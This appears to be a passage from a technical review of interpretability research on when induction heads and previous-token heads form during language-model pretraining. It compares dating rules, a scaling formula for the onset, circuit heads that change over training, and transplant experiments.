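Even with a complete curve, researchers have to decide which point counts as the date. They can fit the curve with a few straight segments and use the first knot, where the flat opening segment meets the rising one. They can also use the first checkpoint at which the score passes a fixed threshold, or the midpoint crossing, where the score is halfway between its starting and final levels.

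Suppose one head's score stays at 0 until step 400, rises in a straight line to 0.8 at step 1,200, and then stays there. A weaker head's score rises over the same steps but reaches only 0.4.

| Rule | Strong head | Weak head |
|---|---|---|
| First knot | Step 400 | Step 400 |
| Threshold of 0.2 | Step 600 | Step 800 |
| Midpoint crossing | Step 800 | Step 800 |
| Threshold of 0.6 | Step 1,000 | Never |

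The threshold is the easiest rule to apply, and it can be used while a model is still training. But the date it gives depends on how strong a head became as well as when it formed. The midpoint avoids this problem but depends on the final score. If the strong head's score later rose slowly to 1.0, its midpoint would move from step 800 to step 900, even though the original rise was unchanged.

The first knot, where the first two fitted segments meet, marks the start of the rise, however high the rise goes. Real curves bend gradually, though, so the knot's position depends on how many segments the researcher allows and whether the horizontal axis is linear or logarithmic. The knot can also fall between two checkpoints, which makes the date look more precise than the data allow.

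Published dates follow different rules among these. Aoyama and Wilcox used a threshold, while Chen and colleagues used the point of steepest slope, which on a symmetrical curve is the midpoint. Two papers can therefore report different dates for identical curves. A useful report would give the rule, the checkpoints on either side of the date, and preferably both the start and the midpoint of the rise.

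### When a gradual change looks sudden

Checkpoints at doubling intervals can make steady growth look like a jump, for example when a score grows at a constant rate from 0 to 100 over 1,024 steps.

| Step | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 | 13 | 25 | 50 | 100 |

On a graph that spaces these checkpoints equally, the curve stays low and then rises sharply, because half of the growth falls in the last interval. Dividing each gain by the number of steps it took removes the apparent jump. The spacing matters for some striking results, including the jump in attention sinks that Xu reports in OLMo 1B, which happened somewhere within a 147-billion-token interval.

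All-or-nothing scoring can have a similar effect. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued this about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger.

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider tested whether models could complete repeated sequences, and scored the results by accuracy and mean rank. Accuracy counts only cases where the model ranks the correct token first. Mean rank averages the correct token's position among all 50,257 possible tokens, so a move from last place to second counts as a large improvement. Both measures changed abruptly, so the jump is not just a product of the scoring.

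The choice of score made a large difference to the date. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider fitted a separate formula to the first knot of each measure. For a batch of 16 sequences of 128 tokens, their formulas put the change at about 9,000 updates by mean rank and 48,000 by accuracy. Accuracy can also hide a transition completely. In the run with the largest batch, the model seemed to fail at the task when judged by accuracy, but its mean rank improved abruptly.

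### A formula for the date

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider mainly wanted to predict when induction heads form, using settings chosen before training. They trained GPT-2-type models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text each, varying the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences and the sequence length from 4 to 2,048 tokens. They saved 30 checkpoints per run and tracked the prefix-matching score of the best head. They then fitted a three-segment curve to this score and dated the formation of induction heads to the first knot, where the first two segments meet.

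Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never developed induction heads. The 29 remaining models, together with six Pythia models, gave this formula:

N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38

N is the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form, B is the batch size, C is the context length, and T is e^13.26, or about 574,000. Doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens by about 55% but lowers the number of updates by about 23%, so each update makes more progress, but less than twice as much. Doubling the context length raises the number of tokens by 30% and lowers the number of updates by 35%.

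The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986 across the models used to fit the formula. When Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider held out a fifth of the models at a time, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the number of updates. They also repeated six combinations of settings with three seeds each. The table compares the formula's predictions with the average dates, which are converted from what are evidently base-10 logarithms.

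| Batch size | Context | Updates predicted | Average of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The formula captures the overall trend, but it can be wrong by a third or more for a particular setting. It also tends to overestimate how much a longer context or a larger batch reduces the number of updates. Raising the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should have reduced the number by 35%, but the number fell by only about 11%. The drop was about 16%, instead of the predicted 40%, when the batch size rose from 128 to 512. Both benefits seem to level off, as Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider suspect. They add that a longer context also makes the right earlier token harder to find. The formula may therefore give dates that are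 too early for current models, which typically use long contexts and large batches.

The dates agreed closely across seeds, with standard deviations of roughly 2% to 16%, but some of this precision comes from the fitted lines. With a batch of 128 and a context of 1,024, the three dates average 127 million tokens and agree to within about 5%, although the nearest checkpoints are at 100 and 200 million.

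Model size had no detectable effect, which agrees with Olsson and colleagues' finding that the transition came at about the same time in models of different sizes. But across the range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half to nearly twice as many updates for the largest model as for the smallest. Model size varied by a factor of about 140 (roughly two orders of magnitude) and tokens per update by a factor of about 4,000 (roughly three and a half), rather than the more than three and five orders of magnitude that Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider describe.

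The formula also has no term for the training text. It dates the transition from batch size and context length, but whether induction heads form at all depends on the text. In a separate experiment, the proportion of passages with repeated word pairs changed how steeply the induction score rose but had no clear effect on when it began to rise. With too little repetition, the heads did not form. When a tenth of tokens repeated an earlier token, the heads formed only if the next token was also the same as before in at least 30% of cases.

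### Dating induction heads in Pythia

Pythia models use batches of 1,024 sequences and a context of 2,048 tokens. The formula then gives

574,000 × 1,024^0.63 × 2,048^0.38 ≈ 0.82 billion tokens

which is about step 390, between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. The study's less rounded coefficients give step 410, and the average coefficients from the three-seed experiments give step 330. All three fall in the same interval. This is not an independent test, however, because six of the 35 models behind the formula are Pythia models.

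Xu gives a much later date, about 6 billion tokens, and uses a different measure. Xu divides the attention a head gives to the token it should copy by the attention each position would get if the head spread its attention evenly, and counts the head as an induction head when this ratio passes 50. In Pythia 1B, the head that ends up strongest had a ratio of 0.2 at step 256, 3.9 at step 512 and 172 at step 3,000. Step 3,000, at 6.3 billion tokens, is the first checkpoint Xu measured where the ratio is above 50.

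But Pythia has checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, and Xu used the step-1,000 checkpoint elsewhere in the same paper. To check how much the ratio varies by chance, Xu measured attention to randomly chosen positions at five checkpoints. At step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, 99% of these random ratios were below 1.5, while the best head's real ratio was 125. At least one head had therefore passed the threshold by a third of the token count at which Xu dates the transition.

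| What counts as the date | Evidence | Bracket |
|---|---|---|
| The score starts to rise | Formula gives about step 390 | Steps 256 to 512 (0.54 to 1.07 billion tokens), if the formula is right |
| Any head passes a ratio of 50 | Best head at 125 by step 1,000 | Steps 512 to 1,000 (1.07 to 2.10 billion tokens) |
| Three heads pass a ratio of 50 | First seen at step 3,000 | Steps 512 to 3,000 (1.07 to 6.29 billion tokens) |
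| The final strongest head passes its midpoint | 3.9 at step 512, 172 at step 3,000 | Steps 512 to 3,000 (1.07 to 6.29 billion tokens) |

The formula and the threshold are consistent, because a score that leaves its floor near step 390 could easily be at 3.9 by step 512 and above 50 by step 1,000. Measuring the same heads at steps 1,000 and 2,000 could narrow the last two brackets. The first head's bracket cannot get narrower, because EleutherAI released no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000.

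Xu's figures for the lower end of that bracket are not entirely consistent. In the text, the first head passes the threshold at about 6 billion tokens, but in a table of when the final induction heads become detectable, one of Pythia's three passes at 0.5 billion. If the table is right, the first head formed before step 512. Measuring every head at steps 256 and 512 would settle this.

The rise seems fast, even after allowing for the spacing of the checkpoints. If no head had passed 50 at step 512, the best ratio rose by at least 75 over the next 488 steps, which are a third of one percent of the training run. It then rose by only 52 over the following 4,000 steps, so the earlier rise was about twelve times as fast per step, though any score slows down as it nears its ceiling. The checkpoints cannot show whether the score jumped or climbed smoothly within those 488 steps.

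The early-training release of OLMo 2 would not help date this transition. Ai2's release page, *OLMo-2-0425-1B*, lists a context of 4,096 tokens, so a step of 2.1 million tokens is a batch of 512 sequences. For those settings, the formula predicts that induction heads begin to form at about step 330. Even if they started twice as late, the first checkpoint, at step 1,000, would come after the start.

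Dahiya and Blondin's dense rerun of Pythia is better suited to the question. Its checkpoints could date both the start of the rise and the threshold crossing to within 50 steps, or about 100 million tokens. The formula was fitted without this run, so the run could also test the formula's prediction of step 390, but only for one seed and one combination of batch size and context length.

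## Does the date belong to a head, a circuit or an ability?

The dates for induction heads in Pythia 1B differ partly because one is for the first head to pass a threshold, another for a group of three heads, and another for the head that is strongest when training ends. This difference matters because, in the three models that Xu studied, the heads performing induction changed after the transition.

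### Heads that leave and heads that join

Xu scored every attention head at the eight or nine checkpoints listed for each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The prompts were 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B appears once and A returns at the end. A head belonged to the induction circuit at a checkpoint if its induction ratio, the measure Xu used to date Pythia's heads, was at least 50. Scoring every head at each checkpoint can reveal heads that performed induction early and then stopped, which a researcher would miss by tracing only the finished model's induction heads backward.

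Xu compared the first circuit in each model with the final one by dividing the number of heads they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The result was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE, and it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when the threshold varied from 30 to 100. The counts below follow from these overlaps, the sizes of the final circuits and the heads that Xu names.

| Model | First circuit | Dropped out | Joined later | Final circuit |
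|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 heads | 3 | 1 | 3 heads |
| OLMo 1B | 1 head | 0 | 2 | 3 heads |
| OLMoE | 5 heads | 3 | 2 | 4 heads |

An overlap of a third can therefore mean that most of the early heads later fell below the threshold, as in Pythia, or that more heads joined a single early one, as in OLMo. OLMo also lost at least one head during training, since three heads met the threshold at 23 billion tokens but one of the final three did not meet it until the end of training.

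Some of the strongest induction heads later stopped being induction heads. Two OLMoE heads had ratios of 165 and 156 at the first public checkpoint and ended at 3 and 1, while another head rose from 25 to 165. Dating induction in OLMoE by the head that rose would place it after 20 billion tokens, even though much stronger induction heads already existed by then.

The number of heads settles long before the membership does. The brackets below use the checkpoints that Xu lists.

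| Model | At least three heads pass | All the final heads pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1.1 to 6.3 billion tokens | 21 to 80 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 10 to 23 billion | 1,350 to 3,048 billion |
| OLMoE | Before 20 billion | 838 to 1,677 billion |

In OLMo, the date of "the induction circuit" can vary more than fiftyfold, depending on which column a researcher uses.

The heads in a circuit do not always change like this. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), Xu found that a GPT-2-type model with 124 million parameters had the same five induction heads before and after brief further training on a different collection of web text. But the model was already fully trained when the comparison began, so the result does not rule out earlier changes.

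### What becomes of a former induction head

A head can lose the induction pattern and still contribute to induction. To test for this, Xu removed the heads that had lost the pattern and measured how often the model still ranked B first. The table gives the change in that rate, in percentage points.

| Heads removed | When the first circuit appeared | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the three that dropped out | −10.2 | +0.3 |
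| Pythia: the final circuit | not reported | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: the three that dropped out | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: one of those three, now a duplicate-token head | not reported | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: another of the three, now attending to the first token | not reported | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 |

All three former heads in Pythia had come to attend to the first token of the text, whatever it was, a position known as an attention sink. Removing these heads no longer hurt the model. OLMoE had one former head of this kind, and removing it also did little harm. OLMoE's two strongest former heads had instead become duplicate-token heads, which attend from the current token to an earlier copy of the same token. When Xu removed just one of these two, the model lost about two thirds of its remaining accuracy.

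Xu concludes that whether a head still matters depends on what it turns into rather than on the type of model it is in. The contrast inside OLMoE supports this, since both kinds of head come from the same run. But the contrast is between only two heads, and no other model in the study had an induction head that became a duplicate-token head.

According to Xu, finding the earlier copy of a token is one step of induction, so these heads changed roles within the circuit. A third OLMoE head fits this account. It was a duplicate-token head throughout and never had the induction pattern, yet removing it lowered the score by 3.2 points, against about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. But the standard induction circuit doesn't need to attend to the earlier copy, because its induction head finds the right position using information that a previous-token head wrote there. Duplicate-token heads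 would fit better with the other method that Olsson and colleagues suspected in GPT-2, in which a head finds the earlier copy and then moves one position forward. If so, OLMoE may have changed how it performs induction as well as which heads do it. Patching the output of the duplicate-token heads into only the induction heads would help distinguish these explanations.

Accuracy was very low at the end of training. Pythia ranked B first in 4.05% of the sequences and OLMoE in 4.80%. A pair that appears once among some 250 random tokens is a weak cue. On whole repeated sequences, the ordinary model that Şahin and colleagues trained was right 93.7% of the time. Accuracy also seems to have fallen during training. Removing heads when Pythia's first circuit appeared lowered its accuracy by 10.2 points, so its accuracy must have been at least 10.2% then, more than twice the final figure. On this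 measure, the ability was not stable while the heads changed, although Xu describes it as stable. The later losses from removing heads also look smaller than they are, because the models had less accuracy left to lose.

The random controls are noisy because accuracy is so low to begin with. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu removed larger random groups of heads from Pythia nine times, and the resulting accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36%, so some removals made the model far better at the task. For the former induction heads, Xu used four to eight random controls per test. Even if a result is more extreme than all eight, its p-value is no lower than 0.11 unless the controls follow a known distribution, and Pythia's clearly do not follow a normal one. It would be better to compare the probability that the model gives to B, measured on prompts with stronger cues.

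Induction heads can also take on a role outside Xu's categories. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) followed function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates. Many began as induction heads and lost the induction pattern as they took on the new role, but function-vector heads never became induction heads. Xu's method would count a head that made this change as a drop-out, though it may have become more useful to the model.

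### What an attention pattern leaves out

The duplicate-token heads show that a head can matter to induction without having the induction pattern. A head can also have the attention pattern expected for a task without helping the model do it. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports an example using sentences that mention Mary and John, then have John give something away, and stop just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified name-mover heads in GPT-2, which attend to the correct name and copy it. Pythia 1B also has heads with this pattern, but removing the top five slightly raised accuracy from a baseline of 90%. Removing the previous-token heads lowered it by 82 points.

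Those name-movers may still be a kind of backup. Another group of heads attends to the repeated name, "John", and makes the model less likely to choose it. Removing that group alone lowered Pythia's accuracy by 33 points, while removing both groups lowered it by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name. The most important type of head also varied between models. In Pythia it was the previous-token heads, in OLMo the heads that attend to the repeated name, and in OLMoE the name-movers.

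A fixed threshold also divides heads into two groups when they may differ only by degree. When Xu removed the three Pythia heads with an induction ratio above 50, accuracy fell from 4.05% to 0.25%. It reached zero only when Xu removed all eleven heads with a ratio above 10. One head can also have two roles at once. In Pythia 410M, a head that attends mainly to the first token has an induction ratio of 124, and removing it alone halves the model's accuracy on induction. So a head that becomes an attention sink may still contribute to induction.

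### Different heads in every run

Xu had one run of each large model, so nobody knows whether the same heads would leave in a second run. They would probably not be in the same places. Fittschen and colleagues started three runs from the same random transformer body, but with different embeddings, tokenisers and data order. The runs produced induction heads in 12 places, and no two runs had one in the same place. Across all 144 heads, the correlation between a head's induction score in one run and its score in another was 0.01. It rose to 0.97 when the body came from a model that already had an induction circuit, because training kept the existing heads. In the random case, neither the architecture nor the body's starting weights fixed the positions, but the experiment does not show which of the three changes did.

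Some of this variation is trivial. The heads within a layer start out interchangeable, so head 3 in one run may do what head 7 does in another. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) allowed for this by matching each head with the most similar one in the same layer of another run, based on attention patterns for 100 prompts. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1 in the first layer but about 0.7 in the fifth, so even the most similar head was sometimes a poor match. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models. But the matching compares only where heads attend, so two heads with different patterns could still make the same contribution.

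Timing can be more consistent across training runs than position. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared previous-token attention in nine runs at each of four Pythia sizes. This attention rose at a similar point in training in every run, but the heads responsible were often in different layers. Trott distinguishes several senses in which two circuits can be "the same", including what they do, when they develop and where they are, and argues that only doing the same thing is strictly necessary.

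### Algorithms that outlast their heads

The algorithm, the series of steps by which the model gets its answer, sits between the ability and the individual heads. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked all three in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly lost that role at 30 billion. Another head specialised in continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" and lost that role near the end of training, just as a different head became better at it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady.

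To see whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the finished model chooses between "Mary" and "John". Some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to steer attention away from it, and a last group promotes the right name or suppresses the wrong one. They then identified the heads in these roles at each checkpoint from the circuit's formation onward, and measured how much of the relevant effect passed through each step. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they did not shift suddenly when individual heads changed roles. This held in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the smallest did not use duplicate-token heads.

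Like Tigges and colleagues, Xu more recently found that particular heads are a poor guide to what a model can do. Xu extended the finding to OLMo and OLMoE, whereas Tigges and colleagues had named the lack of models outside the Pythia family as a gap in their work. But the two differ on how widely models share an algorithm. Tigges and colleagues found much the same steps across Pythia sizes, while Xu found that Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE rely on different types of head for the same task. They also seem to disagree about name-movers in Pythia, which are central in one account and dispensable in the other. This may be because Xu chose heads by their attention pattern alone and counted correct answers, while Tigges and colleagues kept only heads whose removal hurt performance and measured the model's preference between the two names. Running both tests on the same heads in Pythia 1B would resolve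 the disagreement.

### What a test case should record

When testing methods that detect stages in training, it is safest to date a change in the model's behavior. For induction, this could be the rise in the probability the model gives to B after A B … A, dated by the checkpoints on either side of the rise. The definition of the event should not depend on particular heads, including those that are strongest at the end of training.

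A useful record would still cover the heads, separately for each run. It would give every head's induction score at every checkpoint, and the effect of removing the current induction heads as one group and the former ones as another. A list of heads from one run cannot be reused for another. In the random-body runs of Fittschen and colleagues, such a list would have identified the wrong head every time.

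Recording when each head passes the threshold also changes what counts as a false alarm. Suppose a method places a boundary late in OLMo's training, when the last of the heads that are induction heads at the end of training passes the threshold. Researchers who had only the date on which induction appeared would judge the method wrong by more than a trillion tokens. With a date for each head, they could see that the circuit did change then, and test whether the method had found that change.

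## Do previous-token heads form in a transition of their own?

The standard induction circuit needs a previous-token head, so such heads might form first, in a separate transition. The main evidence comes from one small model trained on natural text, in which attention to the previous token rose before the induction heads appeared. But the rise was slow, and in a proof about an artificial task the two form in the opposite order. Studies of larger models did not sample training often enough to settle the question. Transplant experiments show that previous-token heads are very useful to a model early in training, but they do not show when these heads form in ordinary training.

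### How a head attends one step back

The previous-token score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the token just before the current one, averaged over many examples. Researchers usually measure it on random tokens, so that the meaning of a text cannot raise a head's score. Fittschen and colleagues count a head as a previous-token head if its score is above 0.5. A head that spread its attention evenly over 128 positions would score about 0.008.

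To score well, a head has to attend to the previous position whatever tokens are there. In models that learn a separate vector for each position, a head can do this by learning weights that make the query from each position match the key from the position before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* reports this pattern in the weights of a small trained transformer.

Most current models use rotary embeddings instead. These split each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Each pair turns at its own speed, and the match between a query and a key then depends on the distance between the two tokens. For a head whose queries and keys are the same for every token, Fittschen and colleagues give the score at distance d as

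score(d) = Σ Aₚ · cos(θₚ·d − φₚ)

Here θₚ is the speed of pair p, Aₚ is its strength, and φₚ is an offset the head learns. If each pair's offset equals its speed, every cosine peaks at a distance of 1, the previous token. The table shows the result for the eight fastest pairs in a typical head, each with a strength of 1. In the bottom row, slow pairs subtract 6.9 from every score.

| Distance | 0 (current token) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
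|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pairs only | 6.9 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Fast and slow pairs | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | −2.6 | −6.8 |

Subtracting the same amount everywhere helps here because some keys are stronger than others. If all keys were equally strong, it would change nothing, because attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. With the fast pairs alone, a key two positions back that was twice as strong as the rest would score 13.9, higher than the previous token. With the slow pairs added, that key scores 0 and the previous token scores highest. In the trained model that Fittschen and colleagues examined, turning off the fast pairs lowered the best head's previous-token score from 0.99 to 0.08, while turning off the slow pairs instead lowered it to 0.75.

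This method works only if the head's queries and keys barely change from token to token, so some earlier part of the model has to supply a constant signal to compute them from.

### Evidence from a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues used the local learning coefficient to divide the training of a two-layer model into five stages, LM1 to LM5. The model had eight heads per layer and 3.4 million parameters, and it trained on about 5 billion tokens of natural text. It learned a vector for each position and fed it directly into the queries and keys. The researchers saved the weights every 10 steps, or about every million tokens.

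They measured previous-token attention at the last token of 10,000 random sequences, each 16 to 64 tokens long. The table gives the order of events, with heads numbered from one.

| Stage | Steps | Tokens | Changes in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | 0.09 to 0.67 billion | Some first-layer heads begin to attend more to the previous token, and the future members of the circuit begin to connect |
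| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | 0.67 to 0.87 billion | Previous-token scores rise in first-layer heads 2 and 5 |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | 0.87 to 1.74 billion | Those scores keep rising, prefix-matching scores rise in second-layer heads 7 and 8, and in-context learning improves |

The learning rate was constant throughout, so the end of a warm-up cannot explain the timing. It also makes sense that previous-token heads form first, because in natural text they can lower the loss before any induction head exists. For example, "York" alone gives little information about the next token, but "New" before it makes "City" or "Times" more likely. During LM2, the model became much better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest that previous-token heads may have contributed.

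The evidence that this was a separate transition is weaker. The previous-token scores rose in LM2, then rose more over LM3 and LM4, which together take up 21% of the run. The boundary at step 6,500 comes from the learning coefficient, so it is not evidence that the scores changed suddenly there.

It is also unclear what the coefficient detected. It fell during LM3, which suggests that the model became simpler just as new heads were forming. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be involved, but they leave the question open. They saw a similar fall in a one-layer model, which cannot form the standard induction circuit, so the fall in LM3 may be unrelated to that circuit.

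All five seeds of the two-layer model went through stages LM1 to LM4 as measured by the coefficient. But Hoogland and colleagues show the head scores for only one run, so we can't tell from the repeated stages whether previous-token heads came first each time. Their written definition of prefix matching measures attention to the earlier copy of the current token, but an induction head should attend to the token after that copy. This may be a slip in the description, since in-context learning improved at the same time.

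### Why the order differs in artificial tasks

In the simplified transformer of *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, previous-token attention develops last. The model receives N item-label pairs and must then output the label of one of the items. Three numbers control the circuit: α makes each label attend to the item before it, β matches the queried item to its label, and γ copies that label to the output. All three start at zero. The paper proves that γ reaches one half first, then β, then α.

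Matching can develop before previous-token attention because even an untrained first layer passes each label a little information about its item. In this model, each position initially spreads its attention evenly over all earlier positions. The third label therefore gives a fifth of its attention to its own item, the next item gives a sixth to that same item, and the next label gives it a seventh. Information about each item is strongest at its own label, and the second layer can learn to use this difference.

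Previous-token attention has no effect on the loss until matching has begun. The equations in the proof give

rate of α = β · (2N − 2)/(e^α + 2N − 2) · rate of β

so α cannot grow while β is zero, and it grows more slowly than β as long as β is below 1. The delay may be short, however. Once matching and copying are in place, training pushes strongly towards previous-token attention. In the experiments that tested the theory, the researchers lowered the threshold for α and β from 0.5 to 0.1 to make the gap between them easier to see.

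The proof also assumes that the question is always about the last pair and that only these three numbers can change. A more important difference from ordinary training is that the items and labels are random, so knowing the previous token helps only as part of induction. In natural text, it helps from the start of training. The results from the proof and the small language model can therefore both be correct in their own settings.

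In the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues, supplying previous-token attention alone barely changed when the loss fell, whereas supplying the full output of that step made it fall earlier. This suggests that learning to attend to the previous token is not the main obstacle. A head might therefore have a high previous-token score before it passes on the token in a form that later heads can use. In that case, dating the head by its score would make it seem useful earlier than it was.

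Singh and colleagues also found three previous-token heads in the first layer of their network. Each was enough to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. A circuit this redundant may not depend on any one previous-token head, so it could matter little when a particular one formed.

### What the larger models can show

Evidence from OLMo 1B appears to contradict the idea that previous-token heads come first. Xu finds three induction heads in this model at 23 billion tokens but does not count 30 previous-token heads until 117 billion. Pythia 1B first reaches both counts at the checkpoint at about 6 billion tokens, and OLMoE has already reached both by its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion.

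The 30-head milestone mostly measures how common previous-token attention has become, since 30 heads are 12% of all heads in OLMo and 23% in Pythia. It can't show when the first useful head formed, because an induction circuit needs only one or two previous-token heads. The count also includes weak heads, because a head qualifies if its attention to the previous token is 30 times an even share, which is only about 12% of its attention on sequences of 256 tokens.

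The exact share of attention a head must give the previous token to qualify is uncertain. In the paper that describes the method, Xu reports some previous-token ratios in the millions, but the stated formula cannot give more than 255 on sequences of this length. The calculation may instead compare the previous token's attention with the average that the other positions actually received, in which case a head would qualify with about 11% of its attention on the previous token.

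Individual heads formed much earlier than the count suggests. In a separate comparison that required a ratio of 100, Xu found that previous-token heads formed within the first 2.1% of training in all three models. For OLMo, that means by the checkpoint at 52 billion tokens. OLMo also had at least one induction head by 10 billion tokens, so it must already have had a useful previous-token head by then, unless induction worked in some other way.

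Xu also measured how varied each head's output was across different texts. In the induction heads, this variety rose one or two checkpoints before the attention pattern appeared, while in the previous-token heads both changes appeared at the same checkpoint. Previous-token heads may therefore form more quickly, but the checkpoints are too far apart to be sure.

Trott found that previous-token attention rose at a similar point in repeated Pythia runs, which suggests the timing may be fairly repeatable. But the public checkpoints for those runs have a wide gap in the part of training where induction heads form.

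### Transplants and a hand-built circuit

Fittschen and colleagues tested directly whether previous-token heads help a model learn. They trained a 12-layer donor model with 127 million parameters on 100 million words of English. They then copied parts of it into an otherwise untrained model with new embeddings and a new tokeniser, and trained that model on 30 million words of different English text.

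They compared the models by perplexity (the exponential of the average loss; lower is better). A model trained from scratch reached 88.4, while one that inherited the donor's entire body (everything except the embeddings and output layer) reached 70.9. The middle column of the table shows how much of this gain each transplant recovered. The right-hand column shows how much of the gain remained when they instead reset the same parts of the donor to random values.

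| Parts | Gain recovered by transplant | Gain left after reset |
|---|---|---|
| Two previous-token heads | 31% | 87% |
| Four induction heads | 19% | 71% |
| All six of these heads | 15% | 59% |
| Six random heads | −12% | 97% |
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% | 28% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% | 14% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
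| First layer and all six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |

Once the first layer was in place, the two previous-token heads added 50 percentage points. The four induction heads added only 25, about as much as six random heads from the same layers as the circuit. The previous-token heads were therefore the most valuable part of the transplant, although two random heads would have been a closer control for them than six.

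The previous-token heads seemed less important in the reset test, where resetting the two of them led to a drop of only 13 points, less than resetting the induction heads did. The rest of the donor model may have compensated for their loss or helped training rebuild them quickly. So previous-token heads can give a new model a large head start without being hard to replace in a model that already has the surrounding structure.

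The first layer matters so much because its MLP supplies the constant signal that rotary previous-token heads need. When Fittschen and colleagues turned off this MLP in the donor, the score of the main previous-token head fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they instead replaced the MLP's output with its average, which removes all information about the particular token, the score was 1.00. Turning off the first layer's attention heads badly damaged copying, even though the previous-token head still attended to the right position, with a score of 1.00.

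Of the MLP's 2,688 neurons, 2,080 contribute to the constant in the same direction, and the others cancel only 2% of the effect. In a model of this kind, previous-token heads may therefore be unable to form until many small changes in the first MLP add up to a usable signal. If so, the previous-token score could rise suddenly after a gradual change in that MLP.

Copied weights might also carry some knowledge of English, so Fittschen and colleagues built the circuit by hand. They measured a few statistics of the donor's circuit and wrote weights with the same properties into a random model, without copying any of the donor's own. The result had four parts:

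- three first-layer heads that copy the current token
- a first MLP that writes the constant
- two previous-token heads
- four induction heads

Before any training, the two previous-token heads scored 0.97 and 0.99. After 30 million words, the model reached a perplexity of 70.5, slightly better than with the full donor body. This is strong evidence that the circuit's function explains the head start. But the model received the whole circuit at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the previous-token heads.

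The transplants also do not show when these heads form naturally. The benefit was temporary. Models trained from scratch formed their own induction heads after about 15 to 30 million words, and the English donor's advantage had shrunk to about 1% by 300 million words.

Fittschen and colleagues trained another donor on an artificial language of 64 kinds of brackets, in which every opened bracket must close but different kinds may cross. This donor developed a few previous-token heads and no induction heads, so previous-token heads can form without an induction circuit. Models that received one of these heads before training on English formed induction heads no earlier than models trained from scratch. This agrees with the clamping results, though a head that developed on brackets may not have passed on information in a form that suited English.

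### The missing experiment

Researchers could start with little compute by using the weights Hoogland and colleagues saved every 10 steps. They could fit the same kind of curve to the previous-token and prefix-matching scores and compare where each begins to rise. They could also test whether a sudden change fits the previous-token score better than a smooth one. Measuring the score in the one-layer model would show whether it rises on a similar schedule when the standard induction circuit cannot form.

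New runs would need at least five seeds and frequent checkpoints around the change. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) shows that frequent checkpoints are practical, at least for induction heads, because researchers in that study trained a small transformer from scratch and saved it often enough to follow the rise in its induction scores. Researchers should track the strongest previous-token heads in each run, wherever they appear. When Fittschen and colleagues trained the same random body three times, such heads formed in ten different places, none of them shared by all three runs.

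A short pilot run would help researchers decide when to save checkpoints, because the formula in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* is not accurate for every model. For the models that Fittschen and colleagues trained from scratch, it gives 39 million tokens, and induction heads formed at roughly 21 to 42 million. For the model of Hoogland and colleagues, it gives about step 1,400, but prefix-matching scores rose only after step 8,500. That model has no MLPs and is much smaller than the models the formula was based on.

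The decisive part would be to cap previous-token attention in every first-layer head before LM3, during LM3 or during LM4, and then remove the cap, with each run starting from the same checkpoint. The cap should equal the weight the previous token would get if attention were spread evenly. Blocking previous-token attention completely would also remove the small amount that allows matching to develop first in the simplified transformer. Control runs would put the same cap on attention to the token three positions back.

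If induction heads were delayed by about as long as the cap lasted, previous-token attention would determine when they form. If they appeared almost immediately after the cap was lifted, the other parts of the circuit must have developed while it was in place. The reverse experiment would suppress induction attention in the second layer and leave the first layer alone. If previous-token scores still rose at the usual time, and did so abruptly in most seeds, previous-token heads would have a transition of their own.

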